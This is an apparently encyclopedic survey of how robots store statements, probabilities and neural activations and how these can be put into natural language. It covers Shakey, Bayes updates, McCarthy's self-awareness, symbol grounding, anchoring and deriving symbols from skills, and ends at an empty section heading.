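# Symbolic Knowledge in Robots and the Translation of Their Probabilities and Decisions into Natural Language

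## Statements, probabilities and learned numbers inside a robot

Symbolic knowledge in robotics is information that a robot stores as statements, which are sentences that are true or false of the world or of the robot itself. Most robots instead act on probabilities, expected values, or the long lists of numbers inside a trained neural network, none of which are sentences. People who work beside a robot or investigate its accidents still want sentences, preferably in ordinary language, about what the robot treated as true, how confident it was, and why it acted as it did. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argued that a capable robot also needs such sentences for its own reasoning.

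A delivery robot is carrying a parcel down a corridor towards a door that may be open or shut. Its designers could have it store the door's condition as a statement, a probability, or a pattern of activity in a trained network. The translation into natural language would start from whichever form they chose.

### Statements

In logical notation, the statement that the door is open is written Open(door). "Door" is a symbol for one object and "Open" is a symbol for a property, and both can be reused in other statements, such as Leads(door, mailroom). Knowledge in this form is called a symbolic representation, and a program can combine its statements using rules of inference. From Open(door), Leads(door, mailroom) and a general rule that an open door gives access to the room it leads to, the program infers that the robot can get into the mailroom. Nobody has to enter that conclusion in advance,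 and the same rule applies to every other door in the building.

Shakey, a wheeled robot that the research institute SRI built around 1970, used statements of this kind. According to *Shakey the Robot*, its model of the world was a collection of formulas in predicate calculus, the standard logic of objects and their relations. One set of experiments began with 170 formulas. For example, doorstatus(d1 open) recorded that door d1 was open, and joinsrooms(d1 r1 r2) recorded that it connected rooms r1 and r2. A user could type a pattern with a blank and get back every matching statement, for instance to list everything in room r1. The model could also hold either-or statements (box 2 is in room K2 or in room K4) and general ones (an object at one location is not at a different location).

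Shakey's planning program used these entries as premises. Before it could put "go through the door" into a plan, it had to prove that the robot would be next to the door and in a room on one side of it, that the door joined that room to the next, and that nothing blocked the door from either side. Because the entry for one room's contents was "unknown", the robot took a television picture through the doorway to check for obstacles before driving in. When the experimenters put a box in front of the next door along, the vision program measured the box, gave it a name and added a statement that it was blocking that door. The program that supervised the plan then found a route through other doors.

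The number 0.75 in a memory cell has no parts, so no rule can pick out a door in it or apply it to other doors. The number's meaning appears only in the code that reads it or in the programmer's notes.

Shakey's entry for the door also lacked a degree of belief. The program accepted doorstatus(d1 open) as a full belief, with no number attached, and a robot with an unreliable camera will sometimes accept that a door is open when it is shut. Statements can contain numbers, however. The designers stored the probable error in Shakey's own position as another statement, and whenever that error exceeded a set tolerance, the robot took a picture of a corner or a doorjamb to correct it.

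### Credences and belief states

A credence is the probability that a robot or person gives to one statement. The delivery robot can hold a credence in Open(door) and revise it with each camera reading, and the rule for revising it is Bayes's rule. The University of Chicago's *Class Meeting 03*, a page from a robotics course, works through the case with convenient numbers. The robot starts with no idea about the door, so its prior (its credence before the reading) is 0.5. Its camera software is noisy. If the door is open, the software reports "open" with probability 0.6; if the door is shut, it still reports "open" with probability 0.2. The robot gets one "open" report. Bayes's rule gives

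$$P(\text{open} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{open})\,P(\text{open})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{open})\,P(\text{open}) + P(\text{report} \mid \text{shut})\,P(\text{shut})}$$

$$= \frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.3}{0.4} = 0.75$$

Counting cases gives the same result. In 100 approaches to such a door, the door is open 50 times, which produces 30 "open" reports, and shut 50 times, which produces 10 more. The door is therefore open for 30 of the 40 "open" reports, or 75%.

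The 0.75 depends on both the camera reading and the prior. If the robot had arrived at night, when only one door in ten is open, the same reading would have given a probability of 0.25. The robot's own actions also change the probability. In the course's version, the robot has an arm, and a push opens a shut door with probability 0.8, so a push raises the probability that the door is open from 0.5 to 0.9 before the camera takes any reading.

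A belief state is the robot's whole probability distribution over the ways the world might be. With one door, a single credence determines the belief state, since 0.75 for "open" leaves 0.25 for "shut". With ten doors, the belief state gives a probability to each of the 1,024 combinations of open and shut, and ten separate credences do not determine it. For example, if one lock controls two doors, the robot may assign 0.5 to "open" for each door and yet be certain that the doors are either both open or both shut. A robot that treats the doors as independent may assign the same 0.5 to each but has a different belief state.

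Robots need belief states because their sensors give them only partial information. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes observations as partial measurements from which a robot has to estimate the rest. An image, for example, may give good evidence of an object's shape but leave its mass or friction uncertain. The standard formal treatment is *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998), which gives the example of a robot lost in an office building. The robot is almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with some chance that it is on the fifth. A single best guess with a margin of error cannot express this belief, because averaging the two most likely floors gives 5.5, which does not correspond to any floor.

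Kaelbling and colleagues allow that a robot can sometimes manage by keeping only the most probable possibility, but a robot that has discarded its uncertainty has no reason to stop and read a sign. They also show that the full distribution, or belief state, is a "sufficient statistic" for the past if the robot computes it properly, meaning that no further detail of earlier actions and observations would add information about the current state. In a toy corridor of four cells, a robot starts out equally likely to be in any of the three cells that are not its goal. It moves east twice, with moves that go the wrong way one time in ten, and never sees the goal. Its belief state then puts 0.736 on the easternmost cell, 0.164 on the second and 0.100 on the first. The robot can forget both moves, because these probabilities already include all the information the moves gave about its position.

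To act on numbers like these, the robot needs a policy, the rule or trained network that turns its observations or belief state into actions. Kaelbling and colleagues split the robot's controller into an estimator that updates the belief state and a policy that uses it to choose actions. At the door, the policy takes 0.75 as input and outputs an action, such as driving on or looking again.

### Activations in a trained network

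In many current robots, the policy is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot movements. These robots have no separate estimator and no stored credence. Engineers usually take a network that has already learned from web images and text to answer questions about pictures, and train it further to produce actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) puts most recent examples at three to seven billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Besides images and words, models for arms and hands generally receive the robot's readings of its own body, which *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists as joint positions, speeds and forces, the pose of the hand and the state of the gripper. *CogACT2* (2026) describes a typical set of images: one current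 frame from the main camera, one from each wrist, and one main-camera frame from a second earlier. The output is usually an "action chunk", a short sequence of future movements, although most models for robots that drive around still predict one step at a time. In *MANGO* (2026), the chunk specifies where the hand should go, and the robot's ordinary control system works out the joint movements.

Between input and output the network computes in layers. The activation of a layer is the list of numbers that the layer produces for a given input, often thousands of them. No engineer assigned any of those numbers to the door, and no single one of them need mean "the door is open". An invented layer with only two numbers, *a* and *b*, shows how the information can be there all the same:

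| Scene | *a* | *b* | *a* + *b* | *a* − *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door open, bright corridor | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Door open, dark corridor | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| Door shut, bright corridor | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Door shut, dark corridor | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

Neither number alone tracks the state of the door, which is shut when *a* is 2 but open when *a* is 1 or 3. The sum of the two numbers tracks the door exactly, and their difference tracks the light. A later layer can use the sum or the difference, but an engineer who inspects the numbers one at a time will miss both.

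*Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) cites work that found general concepts, types of motion, and physical and relational states in the activations of vision-language-action models. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) points out that a language model outputs words, so a researcher can check which words an internal pattern makes more likely. Naming a pattern is harder in a robot policy because it outputs movements, which have no fixed meaning in words.

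These networks also usually retain less than the belief-state robot. According to Kadam and Parsa, most receive only input from the current moment, because long histories are slow to process and can lead the network to rely on cues that do not cause the right action. Kaelbling and colleagues considered a policy without memory in 1998 and rated it poorly, since it does the same thing in every place that looks the same. If the delivery robot's camera swings away from the door, a robot with a belief state still has its probability of 0.75, but a network that works only from the current frame has no information about the door left to translate. Some newer designs add a memory, for example by saving selected frames for tasks that last several minutes.

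### Four questions about one sentence

Suppose the delivery robot stops in the corridor and says, "The door is probably open." People ask several questions about such a sentence and often treat an answer to one as an answer to the others.

One question is whether the robot can represent its own condition in a form that its programs can use. A recorded phrase may inform a passer-by but be of no use to the planner. Shakey's programs, by contrast, acted on the "unknown" entry for one room whether or not anyone read it.

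Translating a robot's probabilities into words loses information. "Probably open" fits a probability of 0.75, but it fits 0.65 and 0.85 about as well, so a listener cannot recover the original figure. If the robot announced "0.75" instead, less would be lost, but the listener still would not learn whether the figure came from one report or from forty conflicting ones, or how it relates to the robot's probabilities for other doors.

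A robot's explanation may not match what drives its action, and watching the robot will not settle whether it does. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) gives the example of a gripper that closes short of a bowl, where an observer can see what went wrong but not why. Gao and colleagues list an outdated estimate of the object's position, an unsuitable grip and a late movement as possible causes of a similar missed grasp, and a robot could fluently name any of them and be wrong.

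In *Says Left, Reaches Right*, Palnitkar and Kurdydyk (2026) tested whether the words match the movements in G0.5, a vision-language-action model that writes a short plan, such as to "reach for the door handle with the right gripper", and then produces the movement in the same stream of output. When they altered the activations associated with the words "left" and "right", the written plan switched sides in 88% of the cases where it named one. None of the 35 reaching movements switched to the other arm, although 31% stopped. The movement depended far more on another part of the network, a running memory of the instruction. When the researchers forced the plan and the choice of arm to the other side, the other arm reached in 9% of cases. This rose to 60% when they also swapped in the memory of an instruction that named the other hand. G0.5 readily puts its state into words, but in these tests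 the words mostly did not control the arm. The study covers one model and a small sample, and the researchers decoded the movements from the network's output without running them on a robot. They also cite work on other models in which editing the plan does redirect the action.

The listener also needs to understand the sentence. A printout of every activation in the network would be complete, but a porter could not use it. "The door is probably open" is easy to follow, but the porter may take "probably" to mean "almost certainly" and walk ahead without looking. A robot that says this at a probability of 0.75 would be wrong about one door in four.

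## Why a robot might need to state its own mental states

McCarthy's case for robots that describe themselves grew out of his earlier idea about how people should instruct a program. In *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), he proposed the "advice taker", a program that would store what it knew as sentences in a formal language and decide what to do by drawing conclusions from them. A user could improve its behaviour by telling it something, while knowing little about how it worked. In *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense* (1990), he added that whoever supplies a sentence need not know which program will use it or for what purpose. He called the usual method, changing a program's code or database, "education by brain surgery".

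His later papers apply the same idea to what a program knows about itself. A robot in the everyday world often has to find out a fact it needs. To do so deliberately, it needs facts about what it does and does not know. It can reason with these facts only if it can observe its own state and express what it observes in sentences. Descriptions of its circuits or nerve cells cannot replace those sentences, because it is impractical to express what the robot knows that way.

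### Discovering that a fact is missing

In a physics problem, somebody decides beforehand which facts count. McCarthy (2000), in *Concepts of Logical AI*, contrasts this with the everyday world, using an old joke about an exam that asks how to find a building's height with a barometer. The expected answer uses air pressure, but a student could also drop the barometer from the roof and time the fall, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the height. A list of relevant facts written in advance would not have included the janitor. A robot in the everyday world will likewise have gaps in its knowledge that its designers did not foresee. McCarthy (1995), in *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, concludes that a robot will often have to recognise that its memory cannot settle a question and look for information elsewhere.

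His standard example is a telephone number. In the slides *What Will Self-Aware Computer Systems Be?* (2004), the program holds the sentence "I do not know Mike's telephone number" and infers that it has to look the number up. The draft note *Knowledge of Telephone Numbers* (1976) adds that the program must also infer that it will know the number after looking it up. Looking up the number changes only what the program knows, so a planner with no sentences about knowledge has no reason to include that step.

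Sentences such as "I do not know Mike's telephone number" cause trouble in ordinary logic, which lets a program replace any expression with an equal one. If Mike's number is 321-7580, the program can turn the sentence into "I do not know 321-7580", which makes no sense. To solve this, McCarthy used separate symbols for the number and the concept of Mike's number. The concepts "Mike's number" and "321-7580" differ even though they refer to the same number, so the program can't replace one with the other.

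A program also has more difficulty establishing that it lacks a fact than that it has one. If a telephone number is in memory, or follows from what is in memory, the program can find it by deduction. But failing to find a proof does not show that there is none. McCarthy (1995), in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, traces the difficulty to Gödel's theorem. Contradictory premises imply every sentence, so a proof that some sentence does not follow would also prove the premises consistent, and Gödel showed that a consistent theory strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. McCarthy settles for the conclusion that if the robot's beliefs are consistent, the number does not follow from them, which is enough for the robot to decide whether to open the telephone book.

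### Situations and mental fluents

The notation for all this is the situation calculus, which McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, introduced for reasoning about actions. A situation *s* is the complete state of the universe at one instant. Nobody can describe a situation completely, so a program stores only facts about it, and it does this with fluents, which are functions of situations. The fluent raining(x, s), for instance, is true if it is raining at place x in situation s. The expression result(p, a, s) stands for the situation that follows when person p performs action a in situation s. With these pieces a program can store a general law about opening a safe with a key:

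$$\text{has}(p,k,s) \wedge \text{fits}(k,\mathit{sf}) \wedge \text{at}(p,\mathit{sf},s) \rightarrow \text{open}(\mathit{sf},\ \text{result}(p,\ \text{opens}(\mathit{sf},k),\ s))$$

If p is at the safe sf and has a key k that fits it, then the safe is open after p opens it with k.

A combination safe does not fit this pattern because opening it requires knowledge rather than an object. Dialling the right combination opens the safe for anybody, but "dial the combination" is a useless instruction to a robot that does not know it. McCarthy and Hayes therefore add a term for p's *idea* of the combination. The program can prove that the plan will work only if it can show that this idea equals the real combination. Success now depends on what the robot knows as well as where it is standing.

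*Notes on Self-Awareness* (McCarthy, 2004) extends the scheme to mental situations, whose fluents describe the agent's own condition. Its simplest example is Holds(Hungry, s). McCarthy prefers this to Hungry(s) because it makes "Hungry" an object that the agent can compare with "Thirsty" or "Bored". Mental events such as observing and inferring produce new mental situations, just as physical actions produce new physical ones.

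Two of his formulas concern a machine and its battery. In the first, the machine knows that it will notice whenever the battery is low:

$$\text{Knows}(\text{Machine},\ \forall s'\,(\text{LowBattery}(s') \rightarrow \text{Aware}(\text{LowBattery}(s'))),\ s)$$

The symbol ∀s′ means "for every situation s′". The second formula differs by one negation sign:

$$\text{Knows}(\text{Machine},\ \neg\forall s'\,(\text{LowBattery}(s') \rightarrow \text{Aware}(\text{LowBattery}(s'))),\ s)$$

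The negation is inside "Knows", so this machine does know that its battery could be low without its noticing. McCarthy suggests this could happen because a sensor is broken.

Suppose the delivery robot is about to leave for the far end of the building and observes no low-battery warning in itself. The first formula lets it conclude that the battery is not low, and go. The second does not support that conclusion, so the robot has a reason to measure the voltage or pass by the charger. McCarthy saw little use in sentences such as "I am aware that I am aware", but expected more from conditional sentences that state what the agent will notice if a given thing happens. In the battery example, such a sentence determines what the robot may infer from noticing no warning.

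The second formula is crude, however, because it covers both a sensor that fails once in ten years and one that fails every afternoon, which a robot should treat differently. A credence would separate the two cases, but McCarthy and Hayes objected to attaching a number to every sentence, partly because the information needed to set the numbers is not ordinarily available.

### "Why don't I believe P?"

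A robot could contain all these facts and still be unable to use them. McCarthy's 1995 review describes a design in which one part of the memory serves as the robot's "consciousness", and a sentence has to enter that part before the robot can reason with it. Some sentences enter automatically, such as a report of who has just come into the room, while others enter because the robot has examined its own memory, goals or past reasoning.

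*Todd Moody's Zombies* (McCarthy, 1997) illustrates the difference with a stack of subgoals, the list from which many programs take their next task. A program can work through this list without being able to form sentences about it, but then it cannot detect, for example, that two of its goals conflict. To do so, it needs a stack that is, in McCarthy's words, "observable and not merely obeyable".

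McCarthy makes the same demand for the history of each belief. In everyday reasoning, most important conclusions are provisional. A robot assumes that a door it left open is still open, for example, and withdraws the assumption when it learns that the caretaker has visited since. It therefore needs a pedigree for each belief, a record of the beliefs it came from, so that it can revise the belief when one of those changes. Programs called reason maintenance systems already kept such records in the 1990s, but not as sentences they could use in further reasoning. McCarthy wanted a system that could use its records to answer "Why do I believe P?" and "Why don't I believe P?".

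Explaining why a robot lacks a belief is harder than explaining why it has one, because a missing belief leaves no record by itself. Suppose the delivery robot does not believe that the mailroom door is open. If it has never looked, it should go and look. If it saw that the door was shut, it should take another route. If it believed the door was open until it found a fault in its camera, it should clean the lens. If it has facts that together imply the door is open but has not yet combined them, it should think for another second. A robot that can report only that it lacks the belief cannot choose among these actions.

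Being able to state its own mental states would also help a program manage its thinking. McCarthy hoped that SNARK, a theorem-proving program written by Mark Stickel, might one day observe that it was slow because it kept proving equivalent lemmas. In *consciousness* (1987), a mailing-list message, he argued that very intelligent programs would have to examine what they had been thinking about in order to decide whether their intellectual goals were achievable. He added that the field was not ready for this.

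### Why a printout of the machine's state is not enough

A computer can read every cell of its own memory, and McCarthy agreed that machines could have much greater powers of self-observation than people. But he argued that this access would not automatically give them self-knowledge, because of the form of the information they would read.

McCarthy and Hayes distinguish two tests of a notation. It is metaphysically adequate if the world could have the form it describes, and epistemologically adequate if a person or machine can use it in practice to express the facts they have. Describing a gas as moving particles passes the first test but fails the second, because people know the pressure and temperature of a sample of gas but not the position of even one molecule. Nor can anyone use particles to express "John is at home". McCarthy later pointed out that a robot can know the wind is strong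 and gusty without knowing the velocity field that the equations of fluid motion require.

Descriptions of minds as automata, machines that step from one exactly specified state to another, fail for the same reason. McCarthy and Hayes estimate that representing one person's knowledge would take around two to the power of ten billion states, and nobody knows another person well enough to say which state that person is in. *Notes on Self-Awareness* applies the same objection to neural states and to robots. It adds that larger units are more practical because a particular hope or fear can last for years, much longer than any specific neural state.

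This argument is weaker for a robot than for a person, since a robot's exact state is available. But a robot that copies out the billion numbers in its state has not expressed that it lacks Mike's telephone number, and its planner cannot use the copy as a premise. The numbers may encode that fact, as the sum of two activations encoded the state of the door, but something has to extract it. McCarthy's argument shows that a robot needs the extracted fact, but not that it must have stored the fact as a sentence from the start.

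McCarthy himself set limits on this requirement. He thought self-awareness unlikely to be useful in a program that merely computes an answer and then stops. He considered many aspects of human self-awareness to be "bugs" that nobody should copy. He also accepted that some awareness apparently cannot be put into words, such as how the sensation of red differs from that of blue. The formulas useful to a machine need not correspond to anything people ordinarily say, or even can say. A robot could therefore fully meet his requirement and still be unintelligible to a person working with it.

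### Smith's stronger hypothesis

A broader claim often travels with McCarthy's. Smith (1982), in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, a doctoral thesis by the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, named it the knowledge representation hypothesis. It holds that any mechanically embodied intelligent process will contain structural ingredients that meet two conditions:

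- The ingredients are ones that people looking at the process from outside "naturally take to represent a propositional account" of what the whole process knows.
- Whatever meaning observers attach to them, they "play a formal but causal and essential role" in producing the behaviour that shows the knowledge.

"Formal" here means that the machinery reacts only to the shape of the symbols. Shakey's entries for its doors met both conditions, since an engineer could read them as statements and the planner could not work without them. The G0.5 model's written plans met only the first, since they mostly failed to control its arm. An activation in a trained network clearly meets the second, but nobody naturally reads it as a proposition.

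The hypothesis requires more of a robot's machinery than McCarthy's argument does. It covers all the knowledge that any intelligent process exhibits, while McCarthy's argument concerns a robot's facts about itself. He did not require the robot to store even these facts as sentences, as long as it could observe the information and form sentences about it when needed. A robot that kept the pedigrees of its beliefs in a numerical table, with a routine that wrote out a sentence on request, would meet this requirement. He also accepted that people may usefully ascribe beliefs to a machine that stores no sentences at all, even a thermostat.

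Satisfying Smith's representation hypothesis would not give a robot self-knowledge. Smith wrote that a system built out of representations has no more automatic access to them than a camera has to a picture of its own shutter. He addressed self-knowledge in a separate "reflection hypothesis", that a program could reason about itself by manipulating representations of its own operations. He saw no reason to accept that knowing must work as the representation hypothesis describes, and he doubted even the weaker claim that someone could build a system that knows things that way.

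### Robots with nothing to report

The roboticist Rodney Brooks built the best-known counterexamples at MIT in the 1980s. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes mobile robots that ran unsupervised in ordinary offices and had no central system. Each consisted of simple behaviours that ran in parallel and were connected directly to sensors and motors. One robot, Herbert, collected empty soda cans. According to *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990), the part of Herbert that found cans drove the robot up to one but sent no message to the arm. The arm's own routines monitored the wheels and began to reach when the wheels stopped turning, and Herbert contained no sentence such as "there is a can in front of me".

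Robots like this challenge McCarthy's starting point, that a robot must discover gaps in its knowledge. Brooks advised using the world as its own model, which means sensing it continually instead of storing a description that may be incomplete or out of date. This works for a can within range of a sensor, but sensing in the corridor won't reveal Mike's telephone number or the new location of a parcel's recipient who changed offices yesterday. Brooks called representation "the wrong unit of abstraction" only for the bulkiest parts of intelligent systems. William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist whose notes on Brooks record that phrase, lists memory, reasoning and learning by being told among the abilities that require concepts, and therefore representations. McCarthy had wanted the advice taker to learn by being told.

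A robot can seek information without sentences about its own ignorance. A circuit that turns the robot towards its charger when the voltage drops handles a low battery with no "Aware" in it. The belief-state robot of Kaelbling and colleagues is a stronger example. When its probabilities are spread over several floors, its policy can use arithmetic alone to send it to read a sign. A robot therefore does not need sentences to look things up. McCarthy's point still holds in part, because the belief state covers only the possibilities that somebody put into the model. If the designers left out broken sensors, the robot cannot become uncertain about its sensors, whereas a robot that reasons with sentences could be told about the fault and promptly use the information.

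McCarthy's demand for observation also assumes a place where the observations can come together. Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, argues that Brooks's robots have as much or as little representation as conventional ones, and that their real departure from tradition is their lack of central control. Müller finds the approach promising for fully intelligent agents, though not for conscious ones. If Müller is right, a very capable robot could have no part that can answer "Why don't I believe P?". An engineer could still explain that Herbert's arm moved because the robot's wheels had stopped, but the explanation would come from the engineer's knowledge of the wiring.

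Skills create a different difficulty. McCarthy and Hayes concede that ordinary language is not adequate to express what people know about recognising a particular face. By McCarthy's own test, which ruled out automaton states, sentences are therefore also inadequate for face recognition, and presumably for much of what a robot's hand does when it grips a cup. Their design for a reasoning program partly answers this. The program may store pictures as arrays of dots and use any subroutines, provided that it also has sentences describing what each structure shows about the world and what each subroutine does. The delivery robot could then recognise Mike without being able to state how. A sentence such as "this routine identifies people, and it is unreliable in dim light" would be enough for it to decide to ask the person's name.

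In 1969 a programmer could write that sentence because they had written the routine. Nobody starts with such a description of a trained network, so somebody has to discover by experiment what its parts do and when they fail. McCarthy's argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than his rhetoric about consciousness suggests. A robot can grasp, walk and even search without stating anything about itself. It needs to do so when it has to take account of facts that it cannot sense and its designers did not anticipate, or when somebody wants to correct it by telling it something.

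### Inner speech

When McCarthy wrote in 1995, programs with the self-knowledge he described did not exist. The roboticist Antonio Chella and his group at the University of Palermo later tried to build some of it using ordinary words. In *Developing Self-Awareness in Robots via Inner Speech* (2020), Chella, Pipitone and colleagues proposed a design modelled on the way people talk to themselves. When the robot's vision system recognises an apple, the robot produces the word "apple" and feeds it back in as though it had heard somebody say it. The robot then retrieves related facts from memory, which yield further words, and the loop continues. As in McCarthy's design, each step of reasoning can use the result of the one before, but the results are phrases a bystander can follow rather than logical formulas.

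Pipitone and Chella tested a version of the idea in *What robots want? Hearing the inner voice of a robot* (2021). They gave Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot, etiquette rules for laying a table and had it lay one with a person. In one scenario, the person asked it to put the napkin where the rules forbade it. Pepper questioned itself aloud, concluded that the person might be confused, and checked the request. When the person confirmed it, Pepper said that the situation upset it and that it would not normally break the rules, but that it did not want to upset the person. It then put the napkin where the person wanted it. Pepper completed the task more often in trials with inner speech than in trials without it. In *Robot passes the mirror test by inner speech*, from the same year, they used a similar process to get a robot to conclude that the figure in a mirror was itself.

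The napkin experiment is evidence that sentences a robot addresses to itself can affect its behavior, since it compared the robot with and without the loop running. But the test was small, and the designers had supplied the rules and knew which conflict would come up, whereas McCarthy's argument is strongest for gaps that nobody foresaw. The etiquette rule and the request did conflict in Pepper's program, and a listener could learn this from what Pepper said. "Upset" is a human word for that conflict, and Pepper's use of it is not evidence of a feeling.

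## How a robot's symbols come to refer to things

Shakey's planner would have produced the same plans if its programmers had replaced "d1" with "x9" and "open" with "blip" throughout its memory and rules, because the rules of inference depend only on whether symbols match. Something else has to connect "d1" to a particular door. A symbol's grounding is its connection to the things or sensor patterns it stands for. If the grounding is wrong, a robot can reason correctly and still say something false about the room.

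### Harnad's dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only by other Chinese words. Looking up a word leads only to more words, never to the things they refer to. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually decipher the dictionary, as codebreakers do, with the help of what they know about the world, but someone with no first language could not begin. Harnad argued that a program made only of symbols and rules is like the person with no first language, and that any meaning its symbols have comes from the people who read them.

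The argument resembles the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following rules about the shapes of the characters. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) recounts Searle's view that adding cameras and microphones would not help, because they would supply "just more Chinese". *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad was more hopeful and proposed a solution.

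In Harnad's proposal, a system first keeps copies of the patterns on its sensors, which let it judge how alike two views are. It then learns a filter for each category, for which Harnad suggested using a neural network. The filter for horses keeps only the features that distinguish horses from anything the system might confuse with them. The system attaches the name "horse" to the filter's output and can then combine names. If "horse" and "stripes" both have filters, the string "horse & stripes" grounds "zebra", and the system could recognise a zebra the first time it saw one.

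Harnad's practical test was whether a system can tell apart, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. He did not think that passing it would guarantee subjective understanding. He also noted that grounding is strictly a problem for models of the mind, and that a machine that performs well without grounding does not need it. Still, he expected robots to perform better with it. The practical test is the relevant one for the delivery robot. Open(door) should be in the robot's memory when the door is open and absent when the door is shut, and an engineer can check this without settling the dispute with Searle.

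*Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) calls Harnad's symbol grounding problem ill-posed. It quotes the AI researcher Luc Steels, who distinguished "c-symbols", the tokens inside a computer, from "m-symbols", the meaningful signs that people use. Harnad's problem is how to connect c-symbols to the world once somebody has put them into the machine. It leaves open why the machine should have those symbols and not others.

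### Keeping "cup-22" on the same cup

Roboticists took up the narrower problem of linking a symbol to a particular object. Even with a perfect cup detector, a robot still has to work out which cup is cup-22. *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data* (Coradeschi and Saffiotti, 2000) defined anchoring as creating and maintaining the link between a symbol and the percepts that come from the same physical object. A percept here is a group of measurements that the robot attributes to one object, such as a patch of pixels with a colour, a size and a position.

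Coradeschi and Loutfi, in *A Review of Past and Future Trends in Perceptual Anchoring*, describe an anchor as a record with three parts: the symbol, the current percept, and a "signature", the robot's best estimate of the object's measurable properties. A separate relation links words to measurements, such as "white" to a range of colour values. Coradeschi and Saffiotti identified three operations on anchors, called find, track and reacquire.

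Suppose the delivery robot has to fetch cup-22 for Mike. Its instructions describe cup-22 as the white cup on the left of the mailroom table. The camera shows two white cups of the same size, one 20 cm from the table's left edge and the other 60 cm.

*Find* creates the anchor. The robot compares both percepts with the description. Both are white, but only the one at 20 cm counts as "on the left", so the robot links cup-22 to that percept and records its colour, size and position in the signature.

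*Track* keeps the anchor up to date while the cup is in view. Somebody slides the cups around each other until they have swapped places. Each cup moves about 2 cm between images, and the cups never come within 10 cm of each other. The robot predicts where cup-22 should be in the next image, takes the percept nearest to that point, and updates the signature. At the end, cup-22 is at 60 cm and the anchor is still on the right cup. The original description no longer fits cup-22, so a robot that ran *find* again would pick up the wrong cup.

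*Reacquire* restores the anchor after the robot has lost sight of the object. For example, a person stands in front of the table for ten seconds and then leaves. The robot looks for a percept that matches the last signature, a white cup at 60 cm, and finds one. If the person swapped the cups back while blocking the robot's view, cup-22 is now attached to the other cup. The robot will falsely report that cup-22 is on the right, even though its camera, arithmetic and logic all worked.

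No method of matching can solve this last case from the image alone, because the two possibilities look identical. A belief state could at least give each possibility a probability of 0.5, whereas an anchor that holds a single percept discards one of them. Further observation can help if the cups differ somewhere. Broxvall, Coradeschi and colleagues classified such failures and had a mobile robot with a colour camera recover from them by planning actions to gather the missing information. The delivery robot could drive around the table to check for a chip on the far side of the rim.

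Whether the mistake matters depends on the wording of the request. Coradeschi and Saffiotti (2001) extended their scheme to indefinite references in *Perceptual Anchoring of Symbols for Action*. If Mike asks for "a cup", the robot can ignore the swap because either cup will do, but not if he asks for the one he drank from this morning.

### Deriving symbols from skills

In the cup example, a designer chose the symbols "cup", "white" and "left" and decided which measurements go with each. In *From Skills to Symbols*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) set out to remove the need for a designer to make these choices. They began with the purpose of the symbols. If the robot uses them for planning, they must allow it to determine whether it can carry out a given sequence of actions from its current state.

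The robot starts with a set of motor skills, such as driving to the door or pushing it, and no symbols. A state is everything the robot can measure at one moment, written as a list of numbers. Each skill *o* has a control program, a rule for when to stop, and an initiation set *I*ₒ, made up of all the states in which the skill can start. The robot can check whether a skill can start in its present state, but it has no list in advance of all the states in *I*ₒ.

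A symbol, in their definition, is a name for a test on states and for the set of states that pass it. "AtTable13" names all the states in which the robot is close enough to a certain table. Logic then corresponds to operations on sets: "A and B" names the states in both sets, and "not A" names the states outside A. The precondition of a skill is the symbol that names its initiation set. The image of a skill is the set of states it can lead to from a starting set *X*:

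$$\text{Im}(X,o)=\{\,s' \mid P(s' \mid s,o)>0 \text{ for some } s \in X\,\}$$

Preconditions and images are enough to check any plan. Suppose that driving to the door can start anywhere in the corridor and always stops between 7.8 and 8.2 metres along it, and that pushing the door can start anywhere between 7.5 and 8.5 metres. Every place where driving can end is a place where pushing can start, so "drive, then push" will work. If driving were less precise and could stop anywhere between 7.4 and 8.6 metres, the two ranges would still overlap, but the robot could no longer count on the plan. For a plan of *n* skills from a starting set *Z*, the robot repeats this check at each step:

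$$Z_0=Z,\qquad Z_j=\text{Im}(Z_{j-1},o_j),\qquad Z_{j-1}\subseteq I_{o_j}\ \text{ for every } j \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } n$$

The plan is certain to be executable if and only if every one of these subset relations holds. The same test covers reaching a goal, because Konidaris and colleagues treat the goal as a final skill that can start only in goal states. The symbols are necessary as well as sufficient, because any other test that always gave the right answer would have to express the same conditions in some form. The robot does not need a symbol for the colour of the corridor, or for standing at 7.9 metres rather than 8.1, because neither affects what it can do next.

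Computing images can be arbitrarily hard, since a skill might lead from each starting state to a different, unrelated result. Konidaris and colleagues therefore rely on skills that end in much the same place wherever they begin. For such a skill, one "effect set" of possible end states can replace all the images. The robot compares each effect set with each initiation set once, records which skills can follow which, and plans from that record without using its sensor readings again. A skill such as "go through the door you are facing" doesn't meet this condition, because the result depends on the door, but the robot can split it into one skill per door. Other skills change only part of the state. Picking up a bottle leaves the cupboard as it was, so the image combines the new facts about the bottle with the old facts about everything else.

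### The probabilistic version

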